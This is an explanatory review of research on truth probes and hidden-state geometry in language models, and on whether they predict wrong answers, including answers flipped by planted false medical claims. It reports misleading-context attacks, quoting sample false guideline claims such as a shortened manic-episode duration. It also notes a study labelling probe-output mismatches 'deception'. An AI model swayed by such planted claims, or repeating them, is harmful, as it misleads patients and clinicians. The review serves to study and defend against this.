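# Whether internal representation geometry predicts which questions a language model answers wrongly

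## What does it mean for a model to represent true and false differently?

A large language model continues text by turning each piece of it into a long list of numbers and computing from those numbers what should come next. Researchers have found that the numbers for true statements often differ in a regular way from the numbers for false ones. That difference may or may not also predict which questions a model will answer wrongly.

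*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of medical questions paired with false claims, gives an example about managing a melanoma. The model chose the correct option when it had only the question. When the researchers added a false claim about a numerical cut-off, phrased like an official guideline, the model switched to the wrong option that the claim supported. Such claims are short and sound ordinary. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reproduces another from the same benchmark, which falsely reports that revised guidelines have cut the minimum duration of a manic episode to five days. This makes bipolar I disorder look like the right diagnosis. Misleading context is added text that supports a wrong answer, and a flip is a change from the right answer without that text to the wrong answer with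 it.

Outside the laboratory, false statements can reach a model without anyone planting them. Clinical systems give models retrieved documents, health records and patients' own accounts, and Linzmayer and Elhadad point to diagnostic errors that staff copy from one progress note to the next until they look like confirmed history. If an operator could tell beforehand which questions are fragile, it could send only those to a clinician, or check the added material for only those before the model receives it.

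### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it has one vector for each token, a list of typically several thousand numbers called a hidden state or activation. A sentence of 12 tokens in a model with 40 layers yields 480 hidden states. Each layer updates the vectors from the layer below by mixing in information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

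In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Linzmayer and Elhadad put the misleading sentence after the question and its answer options, so the hidden states over the question are the same whether or not the sentence follows. Measuring those states can at best predict a flip, while a measurement taken after the misleading sentence may pick up the sentence's effect and so detect an error already under way. Most research on truth in hidden states instead tests whether a model separates true from false statements in general, with no misleading text.

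### How researchers train a truth probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as truth, from a model's hidden states. To train a truth probe, researchers start with statements they know to be true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used sets of simple sentences that follow a fixed template, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). They ran each sentence through a model from the LLaMA-2 family, saved the hidden state at one chosen token and layer, and fitted a boundary between the hidden states of the true sentences and those of the false ones.

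For a linear probe the boundary is flat. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

A score above zero counts as true and a score below zero as false. The weight vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary and is the truth direction for that dataset and layer.

Marks and Tegmark chose which token to read by testing which hidden states affect the model's answer. They took a prompt that asks the model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, and the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They copied single hidden states from the true version into the false one and measured how far the model's preference moved towards TRUE. Three groups of hidden states mattered: those over the city's name, those over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and those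 at the very end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark used the second group because it plausibly summarises the whole statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, they read layer 15 at the full stop. The layer that best separates true from false statements varies between models and datasets.

Each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and there are perhaps only a few thousand sentences to train on, so a probe can fit patterns that occur in its examples by chance. Researchers therefore test it on held-out data, which was not used to fit it. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%, or on the whole of a different dataset to see whether the probe generalized. The second test is much harder, and probes often do poorly on it.

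Accuracy, the share of cases a probe classifies correctly, depends on the cut-off. A common alternative is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe assigns a risk of flipping to six questions. The three that flip score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three that hold score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of a flip and a hold, the flip scores higher in eight (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same scores classify only four of the six questions correctly. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the ranking carries information but is reversed.

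### Logistic regression and the difference of means

There is more than one way to choose *w*. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels in the training data as closely as possible. The difference of class means involves no such search. It averages the hidden states of the true statements, averages those of the false ones and takes the vector from the second average to the first:

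*w* = mean(true) − mean(false)

Marks and Tegmark call a probe that uses the difference of means a mass-mean probe. They note that it and logistic regression can give different directions even on clean data, as an example with two numbers per hidden state shows. Suppose truth adds +1 to the first number and falsehood adds −1, while an unrelated feature adds *f* to both numbers, where *f* ranges from −3 to 3 among true and false statements alike. True statements then lie at (1 + *f*, *f*) and false ones at (−1 + *f*, *f*). Subtracting the second number from the first cancels *f*, so logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1) and classifies every statement correctly. The difference of means is (2, 0), because *f* averages out. This direction matches the axis on which truth acts, but a classifier that uses it mislabels a true statement with *f* = −2, because the first number is then −1.

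A probe that classifies well may thus point in a different direction from the one along which the model stores the information. Marks and Tegmark also describe a correction for the spread within each group, which restores the better boundary on data of the same kind. To test which direction the model's output depends on, they added each fitted direction to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. A score of 0 means that the change had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. With directions fitted on the city sentences, the difference of means scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were much closer, at 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression did better in the reverse test of making the model call true statements false. The measured distance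 between two answers along "the" truth direction therefore depends on the method used to fit that direction.

### Where the idea of a truth direction came from

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Burns and others used unlabeled pairs of statements with opposite truth values and searched for a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart. As Marks and Tegmark recount, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not", and the label-free method had similar trouble. The classifiers may have detected something that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

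Truth probes detect more than how plausible a sentence is. True sentences do tend to be more probable text than false ones, and a model trained to predict text will register that. Marks and Tegmark separated truth from probability in two ways. First, they included negated sentences, where the relation reverses. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned was −0.63 for their negated city sentences, against +0.85 for the plain ones. Second, they trained probes on text with no factual content that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. These probes did well on datasets where truth and probability coincide, but worse than chance on several where they diverge.

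The clearest pictures of the geometry come from the same study, in which Marks and Tegmark plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which they vary most, without using the true/false labels. In the larger models, true and false statements fell into visibly separate groups, but the direction of separation was not always the same across datasets. In LLaMA-2-13B, statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to statements of the form "x is smaller than y", while in the 70-billion-parameter model the two shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth. They concede that, with statements this simple and uncontroversial, they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

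### When the probe and the answer disagree

A model's answers do not always match what its hidden states appear to encode about truth. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that put a high probability on "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a linear probe on its hidden states favoured "no". The paper compares probes with the models' own output on three sets of questions, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both very small by present standards. For GPT-J, the probe was right on 62.5% of general yes-or-no questions and the model's output on 61.8%. The figures were 88.6% and 84.1% on science questions, and 71.0% and 50.4% on a set of factual claims.

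Earlier writers had described such mismatches as something like lying. Liu and colleagues sorted them by how confident the probe and the output each were, and found that this description seldom fits. In many cases the output was confidently wrong and the probe was merely unsure. In others, the probe and the output did better on different questions, enough that a weighted average of the two beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common only on the factual claims. Liu and colleagues label these cases "deception" without attributing any intent. The probe also made many errors on the factual claims, and the researchers thought a better prompt might well have changed the results.

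Much of the probe's advantage was in calibration: answers it rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. This is less surprising given that the probe had learned from many labelled examples, while the model had answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled examples, its answers beat the probe on two of the three sets. It seems safest to treat a probe as a second predictor that draws on the model's internals. A probe's success does not show that the model uses the property in question when it answers.

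### Three labels that are easy to confuse

A probe learns whatever its labels describe, and studies in this area use labels that sound alike.

| Label | What it is a property of | Same for every model? |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | A sentence | Yes |
| The model's answer is correct | A question and a model | No |
| The model will keep its answer | A question, a model and some misleading context | No |

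Marks and Tegmark study only the truth of statements. They don't assign a truth value to "What country is Paris in? France" because it is a question followed by an answer. They also exclude false sentences that a model produces because the user asked for a wrong answer, which they treat as compliance. The probe in Liu and colleagues' study is similar, in that its labels record whether a proposed answer correctly answers the question, regardless of what the model would have answered on its own.

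Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often a false claim makes them abandon correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that, without misleading context, Gemini-3.1-pro answered 83.5% of their questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 81.3%. After a single false claim, Gemini-3.1-pro lost 65.0% of its correct answers and GPT-5.4 lost 36.1%.

The last label is also noisy. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 444 questions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had answered correctly and asked them again with nothing misleading added, and 20.5% of the repeat answers were wrong. Fabricated clinical evidence raised the share to 73.9%, and a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct raised it to 87.6%, so the misleading text caused most of the wrong answers in those conditions. But a study that samples one answer before the misleading text and one after will count some ordinary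 variation as flips, and those flips shouldn't count for or against any measure of the hidden states.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

All of this assumes that every statement belongs in one of two groups, true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds a third group, statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" or "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". No model can have learned anything about these, but a probe with two categories must still label them true or false, and it often does so with confidence.

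The difficulty extends to real statements. The claim that Bissau is in Congo is false, but a model whose training data never included the name has no basis for treating it as false, so the human label is a poor proxy for what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that a probe score of 0.5 can mean either that the model's training supports neither side or that the probe is weak. They also question reading only the last token, since a claim about Riga becomes true or false at the word "Latvia" and the signal may not last until the full stop. Marks and Tegmark's results give this concern some support. In their largest model, the full stop carried this information for the city sentences but not for the Spanish vocabulary.

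Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose an alternative that considers every token and trains separate classifiers for true, false and neither. Across 16 open models, they report that truth and falsehood are not represented symmetrically, and that statements in the "neither" class have a distinct signal. A small gap between the right answer and a wrong one on a medical question could therefore mean that the model has learned something about both options but barely separates them, or that it has learned almost nothing about either.

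## How is the distance between true and false measured, and in which layers is it largest?

Researchers measure the distance between true and false answers in several ways. Each measure leaves something out, so two studies of the same model can disagree about how large the distance is.

In the table below, *h* is the hidden state of one item, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states of the true and false items at one layer. V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the two groups, each summed over all dimensions. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much items within a group vary in each dimension and which dimensions vary together. P projects a hidden state onto a few chosen directions.

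| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference between means | ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ | The spread within each group and the overall scale of the hidden states |
| Cosine similarity of two states *a* and *b* | *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖) | The lengths of the vectors, and which of the two is true |
| Fisher ratio | ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (V₁ + V₀) | The directions in which the groups spread |
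| Mahalanobis distance to a mean μ | √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)) | Differences in shape between the groups, if one Σ serves for both |
| Signed distance to a probe's boundary | (*w* · *h* + *b*) / ‖*w*‖ | Everything at right angles to *w* |
| Centroid distance in a subspace | ‖P*h* − Pμ₀‖ − ‖P*h* − Pμ₁‖ | Everything outside the subspace, and the spread inside it |

### A worked example

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The true items average (2, 1), the false items average (0, 1), and each group has a variance of 1 on each axis. The means differ by (2, 0), so the distance between them is 2. Each group has a total variance of 2, so the Fisher ratio is 2² / (2 + 2) = 1.

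Doubling every number in every hidden state moves the means to (4, 2) and (0, 2) and doubles the length to 4. Variance grows with the square of the scale, from 1 to 4 on each axis, so the Fisher ratio is 16 / (8 + 8), which is still 1. The two groups overlap exactly as much as before. Hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer, so the raw length can rise through a network even if the groups become no easier to tell apart. We therefore can't tell from raw lengths which layer separates true from false best.

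Comparisons between models have the same problem. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, measured the raw distance between the means of factual and false answers in several small open models and got values from 0.39 to 58.91. The largest was for Gemma-2-2B on HaluEval, a set of questions whose wrong answers a language model wrote. On the same questions, the distance in Llama-3.2-1B was 2.89. Yet when they classified answers by their distance to the means, Llama reached an AUROC of 0.983 at its best layer and Gemma reached 0.727.

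The Fisher ratio corrects for scale but counts all spread alike, including spread that has nothing to do with truth. If the hidden states in the example gain a third number, with the same average in both groups and a variance of 6, each group's total variance rises to 8 and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.25, although the groups are as easy to separate along the first axis as before. The Mahalanobis distance between the means stays at 2, because it divides the difference along each direction by the spread along that direction. Marks and Tegmark's correction for the spread within each group uses the same idea. However, researchers have to estimate Σ, which has more than eight million distinct entries for a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state. Most studies have a few hundred or a few thousand items, so researchers usually reduce the number of dimensions first.

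Cosine similarity has a different weakness, which is that it depends on components shared by all hidden states. The two means in the example have a cosine of 0.45. Adding 10 to the second number of every hidden state would move the means to (2, 11) and (0, 11), which are still 2 apart, but would raise their cosine to 0.98. Hidden states in real models share large components of this kind, so raw cosines are often close to 1 even for unrelated texts, and a study has to compare them with a baseline.

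### One dataset, two questions

The true-false distance has one value for a whole dataset at a given layer. It may help someone choose a layer or compare models, but comparing the fragility of individual questions requires a separate gap for each question.

Suppose the truth direction in the example is the first axis, with a boundary at 1, halfway between the means. Question A has its right answer at 1.8 and a wrong answer at 0.4, while question B has its right answer at 1.1 and a wrong one at 0.9. Both questions come from the same dataset, so they share its length of 2 and Fisher ratio of 1, but their gaps are 1.4 and 0.2. If small gaps do make a model easier to mislead, it makes more sense to check question B.

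A probe with its boundary at 1 classifies all four answers correctly. Its AUROC is also 1.0, because both right answers score above both wrong ones. A probe can therefore score perfectly even when the gaps differ sevenfold, so the score can't be used to tell whether those differences matter.

The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured in the whole space or along the truth direction. Suppose question B's answers lie at 3 and −1 on the second axis. They are then about 4 apart in the whole space but still only 0.2 apart along the truth direction. Two answers made of different words always produce somewhat different hidden states, whether or not the model represents one of them as true. An operator who doesn't know which answer is right can compute only the size of the gap, not its sign.

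### Two averages and a few dimensions

*The Confidence Manifold*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed account of this geometry. They studied 11 models from five families, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions. They appended a right or a wrong answer from the dataset to each question, ran the text through the model and took the hidden state at the last token. On held-out questions, a logistic regression probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 in GPT-2 and up to 0.97 in Llama-3.2-3B.

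Cho and colleagues then tested how many dimensions the probe needs. They used partial least squares, which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most closely with the labels, and kept between 1 and 32 of them. Every model did best with 2 to 8. GPT-2 scored 0.72 with one direction, 0.76 with three and 0.62 with 32. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell only slightly, from 0.951 with two directions to 0.939 with 32. Cho and colleagues take the decline as evidence that the signal occupies only a few dimensions. However, a probe has to estimate every extra direction from the same limited set of labelled answers, which would also lower its score. It seems safer to treat 2 to 8 as the number of directions a probe can use with this much data, and what each direction encodes is unknown.

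Within an eight-dimensional subspace, they replaced the trained classifier with the distances from an answer to the two class means, *d*₁ for right answers and *d*₀ for wrong ones:

score = exp(−*d*₁) / (exp(−*d*₁) + exp(−*d*₀))

In the worked example, an answer at (1.8, 1) lies 0.2 from the true mean and 1.8 from the false one, so its score is 0.83. Across nine models, this rule came within 0.02 of the linear probe's AUROC. In Qwen2-7B, for instance, it scored 0.891 and the probe scored 0.885. Mahalanobis distance did no better, at 0.887, which suggests that the groups differ mainly in their centres and hardly at all in shape. The paper says that every geometric classifier tested came within 0.02 of the probe, but its own results put the one based on the nearest convex hull 2 to 5 points behind.

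The shift between the means also exists in the full, unprojected hidden states. When Cho and colleagues rescaled each dimension to the same variance, the centroid rule scored between 0.72 and 0.91 on these states. Without rescaling, GPT-2's score fell from 0.72 to 0.47, no better than guessing, because a few dimensions with very large values dominated the distance.

The rule needs few labels because it relies on averages, which can be estimated from little data. In Qwen2-7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.64 with 10 labelled answers, 0.78 with 25, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400. Logistic regression did about equally well up to 100 labels and slightly worse after that. In GPT-2, 25 labels gave about 90% of the score obtained with the full data. This could matter in medicine, where experts have to supply the labels.

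To test whether the models' answers depend on the direction, Cho and colleagues added it to the hidden states while the models wrote. Without steering, Qwen2-7B answered 56% of 617 TruthfulQA questions wrongly. The error rate rose to 61% when they pushed the hidden states towards the wrong-answer side and fell to 52% when they pushed the other way. Random directions, and directions at right angles to the learned one, changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. In five other models, the difference in error rate between the two opposite pushes was 2.8 to 10.0 points. The effect is real but small, and the scoring was crude, since a program counted the words that each reply shared with the reference right and wrong answers.

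Two further experiments concern classifiers, so only the steering experiment bears on what a model writes. When Cho and colleagues erased the direction from the hidden states, detection fell to chance. They also swapped a few dimensions between right and wrong answers and found that swapping one to five worked best for flipping the prediction. They describe this as a bound on the causal dimensions, but the prediction came from a classifier run on stored hidden states.

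### Comparison with the model's output, and with its own answers

Cho and colleagues compared the hidden-state scores with scores taken from the output. One of these, called P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. Another, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. On TruthfulQA, the output-based scores reached AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64 in the four models compared, and the probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. On ordinary questions, the advantage mostly disappeared:

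| Qwen2-7B, AUROC | TruthfulQA | SciQ (science) | FEVER (fact checking) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Centroid distance | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Cho and colleagues therefore do not claim that hidden states work better in general. TruthfulQA questions tend to elicit confident wrong answers, so a score based on the model's confidence does badly there. The centroid rule also learns from labelled TruthfulQA answers, while P(True) does not. Liu and colleagues' comparison of probes and outputs has the same imbalance.

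A direction learned on one dataset transfers poorly to others. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA. On HaluEval they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.98 or more in most models. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were almost at right angles (absolute cosine 0.08). Training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five models with at least a billion parameters, but barely helped the GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models are the smallest in the comparison and the only ones without instruction tuning, so it is unclear whether size or the lack of instruction tuning explains the failure.

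All these figures come from answers that the dataset supplied. The most relevant test of whether geometry reveals a model's own errors is in an appendix, where Cho and colleagues had Qwen2-7B choose its own answers on CommonsenseQA and applied the centroid rule to those. The AUROC fell from 0.957 on supplied answers to 0.688. One plausible reason is that a model already gives a high probability to the wrong options it picks, while many supplied wrong answers are easy to reject. This test also measured detection only after the model had answered, using prompts that contained nothing misleading.

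### At what depth the separation appears

Cho and colleagues found the best separation at the last layer in the GPT-2 models, and between 46% and 75% of the way through the network in the larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typical case, the AUROC starts at 0.59, rises to 0.92 at layer 16 of 32 and falls to 0.87 by the end.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, looked at the same question in three models whose weights were compressed to 4 bits each, so that they fit on a consumer graphics card. As in Cho and colleagues' study, the datasets supplied the answers. The linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 or more on every dataset, and they did best at these layers:

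| Model | Layers | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 | 19 | 20 |

On a fourth dataset, of simple sentences about capitals, chemical symbols and the like, the AUROC was at or near 1.0 across many layers, so the position of the peak is uninformative. Aiersilan also computed a measure that doesn't require a probe, the distance between the group means divided by the spread within the groups. For Llama on TruthfulQA, this ratio rises through the early layers, then levels off and stays flat through the second half of the network. The distance is therefore better described as largest across a broad range of layers than at a single layer.

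The same study includes methods that sample several answers to a question and measure how much the answers vary. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.541. This result follows from the design. The samples depend only on the question, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question get much the same score. The result therefore doesn't show that such methods fail to identify questions a model is likely to answer wrongly.

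### When the model's own answer arrives

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, measured the separation between the different answers a model might give, rather than between true and false answers. The study put 2,256 factual questions to four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The questions had 62 possible answers (countries, cities, languages and sports), so many questions shared an answer. At each layer, Rana took the hidden state at the end of the prompt and averaged the states of all training questions to which the model gave the same answer, which produced one centroid for Argentina, one for Chile and so on. For new questions, Rana then checked how often the nearest centroid was that of the answer the model then gave. Before measuring distances, Rana rescaled the main directions of variation to equal variance, for the same reason that Cho and colleagues rescaled theirs.

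In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, and later reached 94%. The other models showed a similar jump within one layer, at 62% of the depth in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B and at 71% in Qwen2.5-7B. A second measure, a version of the Fisher ratio for many groups, divides the squared distance between centroids by the squared scatter around them. It rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value and kept rising for about ten layers after the jump, so the answer becomes readable well before the groups are furthest apart.

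These layers agree closely with those in the other two studies. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues found the best truth probe at layer 16, Aiersilan found it at layers 13 to 17, and Rana found the jump at layer 15. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the layers were 20 for Cho and colleagues, 19 and 20 for Aiersilan, and 20 for Rana. Perhaps a model can represent whether an answer is true only after it has retrieved the relevant fact, but none of the three studies tests this.

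Rana also moved hidden states from the centroid of the wrong answer to that of the right one. Near the end of the network, this corrected 83% to 97% of wrong answers, while random moves of the same size corrected 2% to 4%. Before the jump, the moves corrected at most 1%. The centroids represent the answer the model gives, right or wrong. A question that the model wrongly answers with "Chile" is grouped with the other questions it answers with "Chile", so being clearly near one centroid doesn't show that the answer is correct.

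The study's finding on near misses comes closest to measuring a gap for individual questions. Rana defined a near miss as a question that the model gets wrong when it answers freely but right when it is given four options. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of wrong answers in the three larger models, but only 6% in the smallest. Rana ranked all the centroids by their distance from the hidden state at the layer of the jump. The right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 for near misses, depending on the model, and between 4 and 8 for other wrong answers. This rank distinguished near misses from other wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82.

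This result has limited use for predicting errors. The right answer's rank in the model's output probabilities did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.82, so the geometry added little that the output lacked. The ranking also requires the right answer, and the comparison covers only questions the model had already got wrong, so it sorts errors by kind but does not predict which questions will produce them. The one score an operator could compute without the right answer, the model's confidence in its own reply, had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.66.

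### Choosing the best layer on the test data

A study that measures every layer and reports the best one can overstate its result. Suppose ten layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the random choice of test questions shifts each measurement by about 0.04. If the shifts were independent, the highest of the ten measurements would average about 0.86. Neighbouring layers contain similar information, so their errors are correlated, which makes the bias smaller but does not remove it.

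Aiersilan's results are open to this bias. Aiersilan used 400 items per dataset, kept 20% of them for testing, and chose the layer with the highest test AUROC, averaged over three runs, as the best. With 80 test items and an AUROC of 0.90, the standard error is between 0.03 and 0.04. This error is too large to distinguish layer 13 from layer 16, but it doesn't cast doubt on the general rise towards the middle of the network.

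Cho and colleagues also chose their layers by the score on held-out questions. They ran a check in which they made such choices using only the training data and kept the held-out questions for the final score. The AUROC for Qwen2-7B fell only from 0.910 to 0.905, and GPT-2-Large did slightly better. However, the appendix describing this check lists only the number of dimensions as chosen this way, so the check as described does not cover the choice of layer.

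Rana avoided the problem by using only training questions to find the layer where the jump occurs and measuring everything else on test questions. Cherukuri and Varshney instead report the layer with the highest AUROC for each model and dataset. A bias of a few hundredths could easily account for a claim that a question-level gap predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.58, or that it beats the model's confidence by 0.02, though it can't turn guessing into an AUROC of 0.9.

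### Truth or wording?

True and false answers may differ in how they are written, and a probe can learn that difference too. The depth at which separation appears is one clue to whether it has. In Llama-3.2-1B, Cherukuri and Varshney report perfect separation after the first layer on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. A network can hardly have done that after one layer, so the perfect score probably reflects something superficial about the false answers. The best layer was the third for HaluEval, with an AUROC of 0.983, and the twelfth of 16 for TruthfulQA, with 0.741.

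Marín (2026) offers an explanation for results of this kind in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*. The false answers in many datasets come from a language model that was instructed to write them, and the text carries traces of that instruction. A detector may respond to those traces rather than to the falsehood. To avoid them, Marín had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions, 40 of them medical, from memory, and paired each answer with a correct one of similar length.

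Marín's distances come from sentence encoders, separate models that turn a text into a single vector, not from the hidden states of the model that answers. These encoders are trained to place texts that occur in similar contexts close together, whether or not the texts are true. Marín therefore predicts that an encoder can't separate a right answer from a wrong one when the two share vocabulary and sentence structure, as when "Sydney" replaces "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, or when an account of a retirement plan uses correct financial language but gets every rule wrong. An answer that explains gene editing in terms of protein folding should be easier to detect, because it brings in words from a different field. According to Marín, the results on TruthfulQA support this prediction, and the signal the encoder can detect in that dataset is the annotators' writing style.

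This matters for Cho and colleagues' results, most of which come from TruthfulQA. If style separates the answers in an encoder that has no access to the model, a probe on the model's hidden states could use style too. Cho and colleagues tested for simple cues. A probe given only the length of the answer scored 0.54. They also put phrases such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before the answers and still obtained 0.926 on new questions. But these phrases leave the words of the answer unchanged, so the test can't rule out a difference in style between right and wrong answers. GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, also reaches 0.80 on questions designed to expose misconceptions, which is a little suspicious.

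Style probably isn't the whole explanation. The AUROC on TruthfulQA rises with model size and from the early to the middle layers, and a surface cue in the text would not obviously cause either increase. Marks and Tegmark's true and false city sentences also separated clearly, although they differ only in which names are paired. Marín's prediction concerns text encoders, and hidden states evidently contain information that those encoders lack.

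Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, show how wording can affect the distance between two options. They appended the right answer or a wrong option to each question and compared the hidden states at the last token, *h*⁺ and *h*⁻, at every layer:

adjusted similarity = cos(*h*⁺, *h*⁻) − average cosine of randomly paired completions from the same dataset

The subtraction removes the component that all the hidden states share. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the right and wrong options were generally further apart on BioMixQA, a biomedical set, and SciQ than on LogiQA and MathQA, which test logic and mathematics. Wang and colleagues do not conclude from this that models separate true from false more sharply for facts than for reasoning, because the wrong options in factual questions often name a different thing, while those in reasoning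 questions tend to be near copies of the right answer. They therefore report an association between the type of question and the geometry, and do not claim a causal separation of truth from falsehood.

A second experiment in the same study is less exposed to this problem because it does not compare two differently worded completions. Wang and colleagues gave the models each question with all its options and trained a probe to predict the correct option from the last hidden state before the answer. On BioMixQA and SciQ, the probe's accuracy rose through the middle and later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, it ended up 22 and 69 percentage points, respectively, above the baseline of always guessing the most frequent letter. In the same model, the gains were 18 points on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA, while in the other two models the probe stayed close to the baseline on both. The wording of the options therefore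 does not explain all of the contrast between factual and reasoning questions, though the adjusted similarity can't show how much it explains.

The problem is more serious for a question-level gap than for a dataset-level one, because wording differs from question to question. One medical question may offer two doses of the same drug, and another may offer two unrelated drugs. The doses differ by only a digit or two, so they may lie closer together in hidden-state space than the two drugs do, regardless of what the model has learned about either pair. A study could check for this by measuring the distance between the same options in a sentence encoder. If that distance predicted errors as well as the hidden-state gap did, the gap would add nothing to what the text of the options already shows.

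## Can hidden states show which questions a model will miss when nothing misleads it?

A plain error is a simpler target than a flip, because the prompt contains only the question and the model's answer is right or wrong. Most of the distances described so far came from answers that a dataset supplied. To test error prediction, researchers have to let the model answer each question and record whether it was right. In such tests, a probe usually reaches an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.9 on questions similar to its training data. It is much less clear whether the hidden states add information beyond the model's output probabilities or a rough estimate of the question's difficulty.

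### Before, during or after the answer

As with misleading text, the position of the hidden state determines whether a probe can predict an error or only detect one.

| Position of the hidden state | What the model has processed | What an operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | The question | Send the question to another model or a person |
| During the reasoning | The question and part of the working | Stop, or start again |
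| After the answer | The question and the answer | Check or withhold the answer |

A short factual answer begins at most a few formatting tokens after the question ends. When a model reasons at length, the final answer can come thousands of tokens after the question, and the working may state it well before the final line. Kirin (2026) ran into this problem in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model on synthetic logic questions. Earlier versions of the paper cut each solution just before its final-answer line and called the prediction "strictly pre-answer", but a later audit of 1,557 solutions showed that 56% had stated the correct conclusion before the cut. Researchers can avoid mixing the two positions by training one probe on hidden states from before the solution and another on those from after it, as in *Future Confidence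 Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Predicting from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had generated anything. They then let the model answer and sorted the questions by whether the answer was right. The direction is again a difference of means, but the two groups now contain questions, not true and false statements:

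*w* = mean(questions answered correctly) − mean(questions answered wrongly)

score = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

Here *m* is the midpoint between the two means. A high score predicts a correct answer. The score measures how closely a question resembles others that the model got right. The calculation uses no candidate answers, so the score isn't the gap between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

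They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and used each model's most probable answer so that chance didn't affect the labels. They derived the direction from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to questions about which country a city is in, when notable people were born and who won Olympic medals. They also applied it to simple arithmetic and to GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

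The study has two baselines that don't use hidden states. One is an "assessor", a classifier that predicts from the question's text alone whether a given model will answer correctly. Its input is an embedding of the question from a separate model, and it was trained on TriviaQA, which was also used to find the direction. The other baseline is the probability of answering correctly, from 0 to 100%, that the model gives when asked. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the six models.

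| Test questions | Direction | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
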